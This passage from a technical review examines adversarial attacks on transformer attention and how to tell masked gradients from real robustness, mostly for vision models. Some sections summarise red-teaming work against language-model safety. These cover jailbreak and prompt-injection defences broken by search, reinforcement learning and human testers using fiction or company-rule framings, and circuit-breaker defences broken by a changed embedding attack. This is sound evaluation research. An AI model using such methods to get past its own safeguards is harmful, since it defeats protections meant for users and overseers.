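Their evidence is also limited. They judged success by looking for refusal phrases, and Vicuna is easy to jailbreak, since GCG has a 99.0% success rate against it. They acknowledge that PGD sometimes needs many steps before the rounded text improves, and that working text is much harder to find than a working mixture.

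### Gradients, search and human attackers

By October 2025, text attacks that don't use gradients had become more dependable than those that do. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models using gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human testers. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes texts and learns from how well they work. The search attack keeps the best texts so far and has a language model vary them. The human testers were more than 500 participants in an online competition.

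Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes, such as an email. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, and Nasr and colleagues raised these to over 90% in most cases. Search succeeded in more than 95% of cases against two defences that make the user's instructions more prominent. It also succeeded in more than 90% of cases against three of four detectors of malicious input, and in 71% against the fourth.

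Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Their reason is that the input space is huge and discrete, and small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Their experiments give limited support for this ranking, because they chose the attack they considered most promising for each defence instead of running every attack on every defence. Against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks, the gradient attack succeeded in 96% of cases and reinforcement learning in 98%.

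On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human testers together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans because only one of the hundreds of people trying different ideas had to succeed in each case.

GCG usually finds strings of unrelated tokens, whereas the successful texts from the methods without gradients, search and reinforcement learning, were readable and often presented the harmful task as a company rule or a piece of fiction. Such a text differs from the original in dozens of tokens, so a method that ranks single-token swaps is unlikely to find it. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the language models that produced the texts, which could already write persuasive requests.

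Since these methods don't use backpropagation, their success can't show whether discrete tokens or attention makes the gradient unreliable. It does show that a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that a defence works. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that its prompt-injection detector missed almost no attacks, including those made with GCG. The reinforcement-learning attack got past the detector in every case and made the model carry out the attacker's task about as accurately as a model with no defence.

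## What happens when attacks discard or amplify the attention gradient

If the attention-weight path carries information that an attacker needs, discarding its gradient should weaken attacks and amplifying it should strengthen them. Researchers have tried both, though mostly to build better attacks rather than to test this prediction.

### Treating the attention weights as constants

*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen et al., 2021) introduced the Pay No Attention (PNA) attack. PNA sets the derivative of the attention weights to zero in the backward pass, so the gradient reaches the pixels only through the values, the feed-forward layers and the residual connections. The forward pass does not change, so PNA still attacks the unmodified model.

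Wei and colleagues aimed to improve transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes adversarial images on a source model and then tries them on target models whose weights are unknown. They argue that gradients through the attention weights lead an attack to exploit features of the source model's attention that other models don't share.

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared PNA with an ordinary momentum attack and with the paper's own method, token gradient regularisation (TGR), which weakens the attention gradient instead of discarding it. Each attack ran for ten steps on 1,000 ImageNet images, with changes of up to 16/255. The table gives each attack's success rate on the source model and its average success rate on seven other transformers.

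| Source model | Source, ordinary | Source, PNA | Source, TGR | Others, ordinary | Others, PNA | Others, TGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 49.9 | 62.8 | 69.8 |
| PiT-B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 63.9 | 78.7 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 70.1 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| Visformer-S | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 42.5 | 54.9 | 62.7 |

Without any gradient through the attention weights, the attack still fooled the source model on at least 99.7% of images, so an attacker doesn't need that gradient at this budget. But the ordinary attack also succeeds almost every time, and with a budget this large, even a very poor gradient can be enough. The success rates therefore can't show how much less efficient the attack became.

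The transfer results show that the attention gradient reaching the pixels is not negligible. Both attacks use momentum, so they should differ mainly in whether they keep this gradient, and discarding it raised transfer by 9 to 27 points. Lovisotto and colleagues' medians might suggest that the attention-weight path is about 20 times weaker than the value path. If that were true at every pixel, discarding the attention gradient would flip few of the signs that the attack follows, and transfer would hardly change. The gradient may be larger than the medians suggest because the contributions of many layers add up, and Lovisotto and colleagues did find larger ratios in the last layers.

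### Why better transfer doesn't make the path useless

Following the source model's gradient can raise the source's loss without raising the target's. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the source's loss by 0.3 per unit through the values and lowers it by 0.5 through the attention weights. The full gradient is −0.2, so an ordinary attack darkens the pixel, which raises the source's loss. PNA uses only the +0.3, so it brightens the pixel, which lowers the source's loss.

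Suppose that a target model has the same gradient through the values but none through its attention weights at this pixel. Brightening the pixel raises the target's loss by 0.3 per unit, and darkening it lowers the loss by the same amount. PNA therefore does better on the target because it ignored the source's gradient through the attention weights, which the target doesn't share.

Wei and colleagues' explanation is that attacks with the full gradient exploit "highly model-specific properties of attention". This assumes that the gradient path through attention is useful in a white-box attack, because those properties must be worth exploiting on the source model. PNA's success on other models is no evidence against that.

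The same gains could come from an attention gradient that is misleading even on the source model, for example because it changes sharply over a short distance. A white-box comparison of PNA with the ordinary attack at a small budget could separate the two cases. PNA would do worse on the source model if the discarded gradient was useful there, and better if it was misleading. The table only has source results for one large budget.

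### Damping the gradient

In the gradient of the loss with respect to each head's attention weights, TGR sets the rows and columns containing the largest and smallest entries to zero, then multiplies the remaining gradient by 0.25. It similarly removes the most extreme token gradients in the feed-forward layers and the layers that compute queries, keys and values.

Zhang and colleagues also applied TGR to one component at a time, with ViT-B/16 as the source. Their averages include the source model, so the figures here exclude it by assuming the attack always succeeded on it. Average transfer to the other seven transformers rises from 49.9% to 62.7% when TGR is applied only to the attention weights, to 59.0% for only the queries, keys and values, and to 51.2% for only the feed-forward layers. Removing the extremes of the attention gradient and shrinking the rest therefore helped transfer about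 as much as removing the whole gradient, as PNA does, which gave 62.8%.

The Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) paper attributes the gain to lower gradient variance, which TGR reduced from 38.7 to 4.4 on average across the blocks of ViT-B/16. Part of that drop is automatic, since multiplying a gradient by 0.25 divides its variance by 16. The measurement doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from removing extreme tokens.

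Two other results suggest that attacks on many kinds of network overfit to the source model, and that attention is only one place where this happens. One of the baselines, VMI, keeps the attention gradient but corrects each step using the gradients at nearby images. It transferred about as well as PNA from ViT-B/16 (62.4% versus 62.8%) and Visformer-S (55.2% versus 54.9%), though less well from the other two models. TGR also improved transfer from a ResNet, which has no attention, raising the success rate against one convolutional target from 50.8% to 67.6%.

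In *TESSER*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) cut the attention gradient only in the later layers, which they consider the most model-specific. The cutoff is at layer 10 of 12 in ViT-B/16 but at layer 4 in the much deeper CaiT-S/24. TESSER also shrinks the remaining gradients, rescales them token by token and blurs the image at every step. It succeeded on all 1,000 images against each of the four source models, again with changes of up to 16/255.

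TESSER's attacks had an average success rate of 86.9% across transformers, compared with 80.4% for the best earlier method, but TESSER's average includes the 100% success on the source model and the earlier method's does not. Leaving the source out reduces TESSER's average to 85.0% and its lead from 6.5 points to 4.6.

The reason for the lead is also unclear. Guesmi and Shafique write that they preserve the gradients of important tokens and suppress those of unimportant ones, but their formula does the opposite. With their settings for attention in ViT-B/16, it multiplies the most important token's gradient by 0.5 and the least important token's by 0.9. The blur could matter as much as the attention gradient, particularly for convolutional targets, where a stronger blur generally improved transfer.

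### Attention maps as weights on the pixels

Attacks described as attention-based often don't amplify the gradient that flows through the attention weights. The self-attention gradient attack (SAGA) by Mahmood and colleagues tries to fool a vision transformer and a convolutional network with the same image. It multiplies the transformer's pixel gradient by an attention map and adds the result to the convolutional network's gradient. The map comes from attention rollout, which estimates how much each patch contributes to the output by combining the values of the attention weights, not their derivatives, across layers.

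Such positive weights would make no difference to an attack on one model that uses only the gradient's sign. When an attack sums the gradients of two models, the weights can change the sign of the sum if the gradients have opposite signs. For example, if the transformer's gradient at a pixel is +0.1 and the convolutional network's is −0.2, the sum is −0.1. If the map triples the transformer's gradient, the sum becomes +0.1 and the attack changes the pixel in the opposite direction.

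Mahmood and colleagues compared SAGA with a basic attack that used neither the attention map nor the coefficients that balance the two models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the map from the effect of better balancing. Their other baseline was the best attack computed on a single model and transferred to the pair. PGD on both models with tuned coefficients and no map would have been a fairer test.

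The attention-focused offensive gradient attack (AFOG), which Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, built for object detectors, has a different kind of attention map. The altered image is

$$x' = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}(x + A \odot P)$$

where $P$ is the perturbation, $A$ is a map with one weight for each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel. The attack starts with every weight at 1 and updates both $A$ and $P$ by following the gradient of an ordinary detection loss. The map belongs to the attack, so AFOG also works on detectors without attention. On YOLOv3, a convolutional detector, it reduced the detection score (mAP) from 83.43 to 2.28.

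With $A$ fixed at 1, AFOG becomes PGD on the same loss, which makes this the most useful baseline. Yahn and colleagues report that the learned map improves results by 15.1% on average and by up to 30.6%, with the largest gain on the InternImage detector. AFOG reduced InternImage's mAP from 56.9 to 7.3. If the 30.6% refers to the mAP after the attack, PGD alone would have reduced it to about 10.5 in only ten steps, which is most of the drop.

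The comparisons with other attacks are less informative, because Yahn and colleagues took the figures from papers that used different perturbation budgets. For example, Attention-Fool's 21.0 mAP on a DETR detector with a ResNet50 backbone comes from a small patch, whereas AFOG changes the whole image by up to 8/255.

AFOG provides evidence that a loss with no attention term can still disrupt attention. In one example, the last encoder layer of DETR at first connected a point on an elephant with the rest of the animal, but that connection had disappeared by the eighth step. In two failed attacks, the attention pattern around the object survived. These are only a few images, and the attention could have changed because the features changed.

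### Attacking the scores of a detector

*Corrupting Attention* aims directly at the encoder's attention scores. It first runs the detector on the clean image and finds the tokens that lie inside detected objects. For each of those tokens, it sets a target for the scores, and PGD then changes the image to minimise the squared distance to that target:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\big(z_s(x+\delta) - z^*_s\big)^2$$

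Here $z_s$ is the score for token $s$, $z^*_s$ is its target, and $S$ is the number of tokens. One target, dispersion, sets all scores to zero, so attention is spread equally over all tokens. Another, re-ranking, reverses the order of the scores. There is no detection loss.

A ten-step attack targeting dispersion, with a total perturbation of at most 8/255, reduced the mAP of DETR with a ResNet50 backbone from 42.1 to 0.97. Random noise of the same size left it at 39.9. The next table compares this attack with AFOG and with AFOG-V, a variant whose loss is designed to make the detector find no objects. All three used the same budget and number of steps. The DETR models use dot-product attention, while the others are DINO models, which use the sparser deformable attention.

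| Detector | No attack | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

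*Corrupting Attention* compares its results with AFOG but not with AFOG-V, which beats dispersion on all six DINO detectors. Re-ranking scores 1.44 on Swin-L, which is better than AFOG-V. Attacking attention has a clear advantage only on the two DETR models, and the paper doesn't include a well-tuned PGD attack on a detection loss for those models. So part of the apparent advantage over AFOG comes from AFOG's choice of loss.

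Another experiment tested the effect of softmax more directly. It measured the distance to the target after softmax instead of before it, with the same model, targets and attack. The mAP on DETR with ResNet50 rose from 0.97 to 7.96 for dispersion and from 1.28 to 7.45 for re-ranking. The paper takes this as confirmation that softmax weakens the gradient. The result fits saturation, since only the loss measured after softmax sends its gradient back through that softmax.

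But the two losses also reward different changes. Two tokens with weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 differ by only 0.0009 after softmax, but their scores before softmax differ by 2.3. A loss on the scores therefore pushes the attack to alter many tokens that receive almost no attention, which may damage the features the decoder uses. Even with the loss on the weights, the attack cut the detector's mAP by 81%, so the gradient through the softmax was still useful.

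The attack also works well through several layers. Targeting the first encoder layer reduced mAP to 3.60, the third to 7.36 and the sixth to 0.97. The gradient from the sixth layer's scores has to pass back through five earlier attention layers to reach the pixels, so this result suggests that those layers don't block most of the useful gradient. However, the sixth layer has the advantage of feeding the decoder directly, and the gradient can bypass the earlier softmaxes through the values and residual connections.

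Transfer between detectors does not fit the idea that attention is highly model-specific. Images that the attack computed on DETR reduced the mAP of DINO with ResNet50 to 12.19, compared with 17.81 for AFOG. Images computed on DINO reduced DETR's mAP to 12.35, compared with 13.20 for AFOG. An attack aimed only at attention therefore transferred at least as well as one aimed at the detector's output, even though the two detectors use different kinds of attention. However, both detectors have a ResNet50 in front of the transformer, so the images may have fooled the second detector by disrupting similar features there.

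### Subtracting one attention map from another

Another way to vary the gradient is to change the attention mechanism. Differential attention computes two attention maps, $A_1$ and $A_2$, from separate queries and keys, and outputs $(A_1 - \lambda A_2)V$. The subtraction is meant to cancel attention to irrelevant tokens. The factor $\lambda$ normally starts at 0.8 and changes during training.

Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this design makes attention more sensitive to small changes in the input. If $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of the two maps, the gradient of their difference satisfies

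$$\|\nabla A_1 - \lambda \nabla A_2\|^2 = \|\nabla A_1\|^2 + \lambda^2\|\nabla A_2\|^2 - 2\lambda\,\|\nabla A_1\|\,\|\nabla A_2\|\cos\theta$$

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and $\lambda = 0.8$. If they point the same way, the combined gradient has length 0.2. If they are at right angles, it has length 1.28, and if they point in opposite directions, it has length 1.8. Takahashi and colleagues expect training to favour opposite directions, because the subtraction sharpens attention best when one map rises where the other falls. In their single-layer models, the two gradients mostly opposed each other.

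The formula is correct, but it doesn't prove that differential attention is more sensitive than ordinary attention. That also depends on how large the gradient of $A_1$ is compared with the gradient of an ordinary attention map. The paper's bound on the ratio of the two Lipschitz constants doesn't prove greater sensitivity either, because its proof divides one upper bound by another, and the ratio of two upper bounds doesn't limit the ratio of the quantities themselves.

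The experiments give better support. Single-layer vision transformers with differential attention were easier to fool than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, under both small changes and patches. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 1/255, PGD succeeded in 40.7% of cases when $\lambda$ started at 0.5, 85.0% at 0.8 and 41.6% at 0.95. If the gradients oppose each other and nothing else changes, a larger $\lambda$ should only increase sensitivity, so the formula can't explain the drop at 0.95. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that too much subtraction has a different effect.

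The results also depended on depth in experiments on CIFAR-10 models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers. With perturbations limited to 1/255, PGD and AutoAttack succeeded most often against the single-layer differential model and less often as layers were added, until the differential models were more robust than ordinary ones. At 4/255, both kinds of model were easy to fool at every depth. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, needed larger changes to fool deeper differential models on every image.

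Takahashi and colleagues explain this by noise cancellation. Each layer multiplies a disturbance by the layer's sensitivity $L$ and by a factor $\alpha$ that accounts for the noise the subtraction removes, so the bound on the disturbance after $D$ layers is $(\alpha L)^D$. If $L = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the bound shrinks to 0.9 of the disturbance's original size after one layer and to 0.28 after twelve. But they assume that $\alpha$ is below 1 for differential attention and about 1 for ordinary attention, so the theory can't show that cancellation occurs.

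Gradient masking could produce part of the same pattern. The attention maps of deeper differential models were more sensitive to random noise on average, yet attacks at 1/255 succeeded less often. A model whose gradients are large but change quickly could behave this way. The AutoAttack results make simple masking less likely but don't rule it out. Restarting PGD from three random points raised its success rate, so the single runs had missed some adversarial examples, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

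On Tiny ImageNet, four layers did not protect the differential model from PGD at 1/255. The attack succeeded on 28.2% of images, compared with 23.1% for the ordinary model. At 4/255, the success rates were 63.2% and 64.9%. These rates are low for undefended models, so the PGD attack may have been weak. Bai and colleagues' undefended DeiT-S had no accuracy left under AutoAttack at 4/255, though on a different dataset.

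### Saturation, noise or both

If saturation is the problem, the attention gradient is too small, and an attacker would do better to enlarge or bypass it. The clearest evidence for this is the comparison on DETR, where a loss on the scores worked much better than a loss on the weights. A noisy or model-specific gradient explains the transfer experiments better. Discarding the attention gradient changed transfer by up to 27 points, which would not have happened if that gradient were almost zero. Smoothing the gradient over nearby images also sometimes helped as much as discarding the attention part.

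PNA's near-perfect success on the source models fits both accounts, because an attacker loses little by discarding a gradient that saturation has made tiny or one that points the wrong way. Differential attention doesn't distinguish between the accounts either. It changes what the model computes as well as its gradients, so the changed model may simply be easier to fool.

Both problems may also have the same cause, large attention scores, which leave softmax almost flat for most inputs but very steep, over a short distance, for a few. The typical gradient through the attention weights is then tiny, as Lovisotto and colleagues measured, while the few steep slopes dominate the total and can mislead an attack that takes larger steps. The steep slopes also occur at different inputs in different models, which would hurt transfer. TGR removes the most extreme gradient entries, and it succeeds when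 applied to attention alone, as this explanation predicts. However, its similar gain on a ResNet shows that extreme gradients can harm transfer without softmax attention.

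## How to tell masked gradients from real robustness

An attack can fail on an image because the model is robust, because its gradients are masked, or because the attack used too few steps or an unsuitable loss even though the gradient was usable. The dispute about attention is partly about how to tell these cases apart.

Athalye and colleagues point out that a single working attack shows that a defence fails, while a defender would have to show that no attack can succeed. The clearest evidence of masking is therefore an adversarial example within the budget that gradient attacks missed and another method found. Without such an example, researchers look for results that would be strange if the gradient were working properly.

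### Comparing attacks

PGD can reach any image that FGSM can, and it can change direction between steps, so it should fool the model at least as often. If FGSM does better, Athalye and colleagues suspect that PGD is stuck at a local optimum. But some masked networks pass this test. The FGSM-trained network that Gomes examined kept 77% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD, so PGD was the stronger attack, as expected. Gomes therefore also treats a very large gap between the two attacks as suspicious, although an undefended ResNet-18 in the same study has one too, with 43% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

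White-box attacks should also beat attacks that don't use the model's gradient, such as gradient-free search and adversarial examples transferred from another model, because a white-box attacker has all the same options and more. If a gradient-free attack wins, something is wrong with the gradient attack. A loss doesn't show that the gradient attack is working, since the gradient-free attack may have searched badly. Athalye and colleagues include a cruder test, in which trying 100,000 random points within the budget should not turn up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Passing it means little, because random changes rarely fool a network.

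A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy should fall as the budget grows. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, so accuracy should reach 0%. The ballot classifier failed this test, with 64.4% accuracy at the full budget. However, a network with masked gradients can still pass, because a poor gradient is often good enough when the budget is unlimited. Five of the six networks that Gomes identified as masked fell to 0%.

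Extra steps should not weaken an attack that keeps the best image found so far. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, the attack was too short. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. A levelled-off accuracy curve is less conclusive, because accuracy also levels off when an attack follows a misleading gradient.

Ordinary vision transformers mostly pass these comparisons. PGD beat FGSM in tests by Mahmood and colleagues, and it beat random search in patch experiments by Lovisotto and colleagues. But at the small budget of 0.001, PGD still overstated the accuracy of one Swin-B by 36 points.

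### Measuring how far the gradient misleads

Gomes objects that such tests are slow and mostly give yes-or-no answers, and proposes five measurements of the gradient itself. The two that worked best were FGSM–PGD similarity and PGD collinearity. The first compares the change made by FGSM with the total change after ten steps of PGD, and the second compares the changes from consecutive PGD iterations. Both use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

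If both attacks push every pixel value to its limit, the FGSM–PGD similarity equals $1 - 2q$, where $q$ is the share of values that the attacks push in opposite directions. A similarity of 0.72 then means that $q$ is 14%, while 0.07 means that $q$ is about 47%. In the second case, the first gradient predicts the final direction little better than chance.

The table shows results for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The first five columns give accuracy in per cent, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 except where there is no limit. SPSA is a gradient-free attack. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are published defences, and gradient clipping here means limiting the weight updates during otherwise ordinary training.

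| Training | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | PGD, no limit | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| On FGSM examples | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 4.0 | 39.0 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
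| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| AWP | 64.0 | 60.5 | 63.0 | 0.0 | 57.0 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Only AutoAttack reveals that PGD missed adversarial examples for more than a quarter of the images with Feature Scatter. The first four columns look almost normal because PGD beats FGSM, SPSA does about as well as PGD, and an unlimited attack succeeds every time. Both similarity scores are clearly lower than for AWP, which is also a warning sign, and they take much less computation than AutoAttack.

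But the undefended network in the first row scores as low as the worst masked ones. Its gradient also changes direction quickly over a distance of 8/255, but PGD still finds an adversarial example because they are so common. A low score on a normally trained transformer would therefore not show that its gradient is masked.

The other measurements have a similar bias towards masking by sharp curvature. Linearisation error is the relative difference between the score that the slope predicts for the altered image and the score the network actually gives. At 8/255 it was 11.3 for the FGSM-trained network and 0.2 for one trained on PGD examples. The average length of the gradient was 0.742 for the first network and 0.008 for the second, so Gomes reads a long gradient as a sign of masking. (The fifth measurement compares the gradient at the image with the one at the nearest decision boundary, and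 did worst.)

With saturated attention, PGD would instead follow the gradient through the values in much the same direction at every step. All of these scores could then look normal even though the attack missed every example that requires redirecting attention. Gomes judged the measurements partly by how well they tracked the gap between FGSM and stronger attacks, a criterion that favours measurements that detect curvature.

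The scores also depend on the architecture. Gomes recommends first measuring a network of the same kind that is known to be robust. The study tested only ResNets, so it provides no baseline for a transformer.

### A front end that misleads AutoAttack

Some transformers have badly masked gradients for reasons unrelated to attention. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small convolutional denoiser with a residual connection in front of an already trained classifier. They trained only the denoiser, using adversarial examples and a very low learning rate, for at most one pass through the data. The trained denoiser barely changes the image, and nothing in it rounds or blocks the gradient.

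The next table shows percentage accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Zero-order PGD estimates the gradient by changing groups of pixels and measuring how the loss changes. The last row shows PGD that skips the denoiser when computing the gradient, a simple form of the approximate backward pass that Athalye and colleagues introduced.

| Attack | ViT | ViT with denoiser | ResNet-18 with denoiser | Three ViTs with denoisers |
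|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 97 | 91 | 96 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 0 | 96 | 88 | 96 |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | – | 85 | 75 | – |
| Square Attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| Zero-order PGD | 10 | 10 | 5 | 65 |
| PGD bypassing the denoiser | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Comparing gradient attacks with gradient-free ones shows that the single ViT has masked gradients. Gradient attacks leave 85% accuracy and Square Attack leaves 1%, so adversarial examples exist for nearly every image, but gradient attacks miss most of them. Boytsov and colleagues found the normal order, in which gradient attacks are stronger, in adversarially trained networks without a denoiser. A ResNet-50, for example, kept 53% accuracy under PGD and 62% under zero-order PGD.

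The defence in the last column defeats this test by picking one of three models at random for every query. Square Attack keeps a change if the output improves, but now the output also depends on which model was picked. For this reason, three ordinary ViTs without denoisers kept 78% accuracy under Square Attack, though PGD cut them to 1%. Both kinds of attack fail when the ensemble also masks gradients. AutoAttack's version for random defences, with Square Attack added, left the three ViTs with denoisers at 74%, compared with 66.6% for the best RobustBench model trained without extra data.

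The defence scored even higher under AutoAttack when Boytsov and colleagues first trained the classifiers adversarially at 2/255. A random ensemble of these classifiers with denoisers kept 90.8% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 18.2% on images that the attack computed on the classifier alone and then transferred to the ensemble. The paper doesn't name the classifier in this experiment, so it may not be a transformer.

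Boytsov and colleagues checked the ResNet-152 version for numerical causes. No gradient was infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% of the values were below 0.01. The denoiser made the extreme values 10 to 100 times more extreme. A gradient can thus be large, free of numerical errors and still useless to an attacker. They did not repeat this check on the ViT, but attention is unlikely to be the cause there, since the denoiser protects ResNets in the same way. The attack that reduced the ViT's accuracy to 0% also sent its gradient back through every attention layer.

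Another standard test, increasing the attacker's budget, would have shown that these models had masked gradients. Their accuracy fell slowly as the budget grew and did not reach zero even when the attacker could change every pixel completely.

### Prompt-tuned vision transformers

An evaluation that takes the gradient of the wrong function can produce all the signs of masking. Prompt tuning keeps a trained transformer fixed and adds a few trainable vectors, called the prompt, to its input tokens. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) combined prompt tuning with adversarial training on a ViT-B. The model correctly classified 93.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images, 87.6% under ten-step PGD and 78.9% under single-step FGSM.

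Eskandar and colleagues took FGSM's better result as a clear sign of obfuscated gradients. They then designed an adaptive attack that includes the prompt when it computes each gradient, and accuracy fell to 1.2%.

The paper's description suggests that the first PGD attack used the gradient of the original transformer without the prompt. If so, the "adaptive" attack is ordinary PGD on the complete model, the complete model's gradient was already useful, and training had made the prompt resist attacks computed on the transformer without it. FGSM may have done better than the first PGD attack because its single step fits the attack less closely to the wrong model than PGD's ten steps do.

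The comparison with a gradient-free attack supports this reading. In a variant with prompts in every layer, accuracy was 90.3% under PGD without the prompt and 5.1% under RayS, which uses only the predicted label. With the prompt included, PGD reduced accuracy to 3.0%, so it outperformed RayS, as gradient attacks normally do, once it attacked the right model. Both tests correctly showed that the evaluation was broken, but neither distinguished a useless gradient from a gradient of the wrong model.

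After training with the corrected attack, one version kept 38.3% accuracy under PGD and 19.9% under AutoAttack. The study's AutoAttack figures need some caution, because another model in the comparison kept 15.3% under AutoAttack and 12.1% under PGD, even though AutoAttack is supposed to be the stronger attack.

### Circuit breakers in language models

For language models, the equivalent of the unlimited image attack is an embedding attack with no size limit. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) became suspicious of the circuit breaker defence because it appeared to withstand such an attack. Circuit breakers are a training method meant to disrupt a model's internal representations when it begins to produce harmful text. The original evaluation reported attack success rates of 15.7% against a protected Mistral-7B and 9.6% against a protected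 Llama-3-8B.

Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack. They followed the sign of the gradient, because following the gradient itself had made the attack very sensitive to its step size. They also started from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of x's. Together, these two changes raised success to 57.2% on one model and 51.7% on the other. Finally, they generated a response after every five steps, which gave them 20 responses per request instead of one. Success then reached 100% on both models.

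The last change added more than 40 points without altering any gradient, so much of the apparent robustness came from how the evaluation looked for a success. The first two changes were made together, so their joint gain can't show whether gradient size had been a problem, and the study doesn't examine attention. It shows only that a surprising score under an unlimited attack is a good reason to check the attack. Schwinn and Geisler note that the 100% rule comes from other fields and may not automatically carry over to language models.

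### Masking without attention

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence built on a ResNet-152 rather than a transformer, shows the same symptoms. It gives the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and collects predictions from several layers. A step called CrossMax then rescales these predictions and takes the third-highest score for each class. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but only about 11% under an attack adapted to the defence.

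They first plotted the loss at many points on a plane through the image, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example and the other at right angles to it. The resulting surface was full of spikes. It became much smoother when they switched off the randomness, so the noise was one cause, but a clear local minimum remained. Such a plot is easy to read but shows only two of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. It also requires an adversarial example to point towards, because without one a saturated model could look as flat as a robust one.

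A second check tests the attack instead of the model. The evaluator retrains the network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. The original evaluation code found these planted examples in only 60% of cases. The same check would work on a vision transformer, because it leaves all the attention layers in place. But an attack might find the planted examples using only the gradient through the values, so passing the check would not prove that the gradient through the attention weights is useful.

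The defence's inventors had argued that its gradients look meaningful to people, as those of robust models often do. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that they do, but still broke the model. This weakens the part of Jain and Dutta's case for their attack that relies on meaningful-looking gradients being a sign of robustness.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The standard tests don't show where in a network the gradient goes wrong. Four experiments could show whether it goes wrong in attention, and how. The table gives the expected result of each experiment if the gradient through the attention weights is rounded to zero, truly close to zero because of saturation, large but misleading, or accurate.

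| Experiment | Underflow | Saturation | Misleading slopes | Accurate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the attack in 64-bit arithmetic | stronger attack | no change | no change | no change |
| Hold the attention weights constant in the backward pass | little change | little change | stronger attack | weaker attack or no change |
| Count the pixels where the attention-weight path changes the gradient's sign | few | few | many | few or many |
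| Compute the attack on a model with smaller scores and test it on the original | more errors | more errors | more errors | no more errors |

Running the attack in 64-bit arithmetic also repairs the softmax at the output, so the attack should use a loss based on the logits. Otherwise, any improvement could come from the output softmax rather than from attention. A quicker test is to compute the first gradient at both precisions and count how many signs differ. Jain and Dutta report neither experiment, and Yu and colleagues analysed rounding in the cross-entropy gradient, not inside the attention layers.

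The PNA attack already treats attention weights as constant when it computes gradients, but its published success rates on its source models, at a perturbation size of 16/255, are too close to 100% to distinguish masked gradients from real robustness. Repeating those runs at 0.001 or 0.003 would leave room for a difference between PNA and an attack that uses the full gradient. If they didn't differ, the result would still be ambiguous, because saturation could be masking a useful attack route through the attention weights, or the model might have no such route.

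**Sign changes.** Let $g$ be the full gradient at the pixels and $u$ the gradient with the attention weights held constant. The attention-weight path then contributes $g - u$. It can point against $u$ at many pixels without affecting PGD, because the sign of the total changes only where the path is also larger than $u$. To first order, a step of size $\alpha$ along the signs of $u$ raises the loss by

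$$\alpha \sum_k \mathrm{sign}(u_k)\,g_k = \alpha\Big(\sum_k |g_k| - 2\sum_{k \in D} |g_k|\Big)$$

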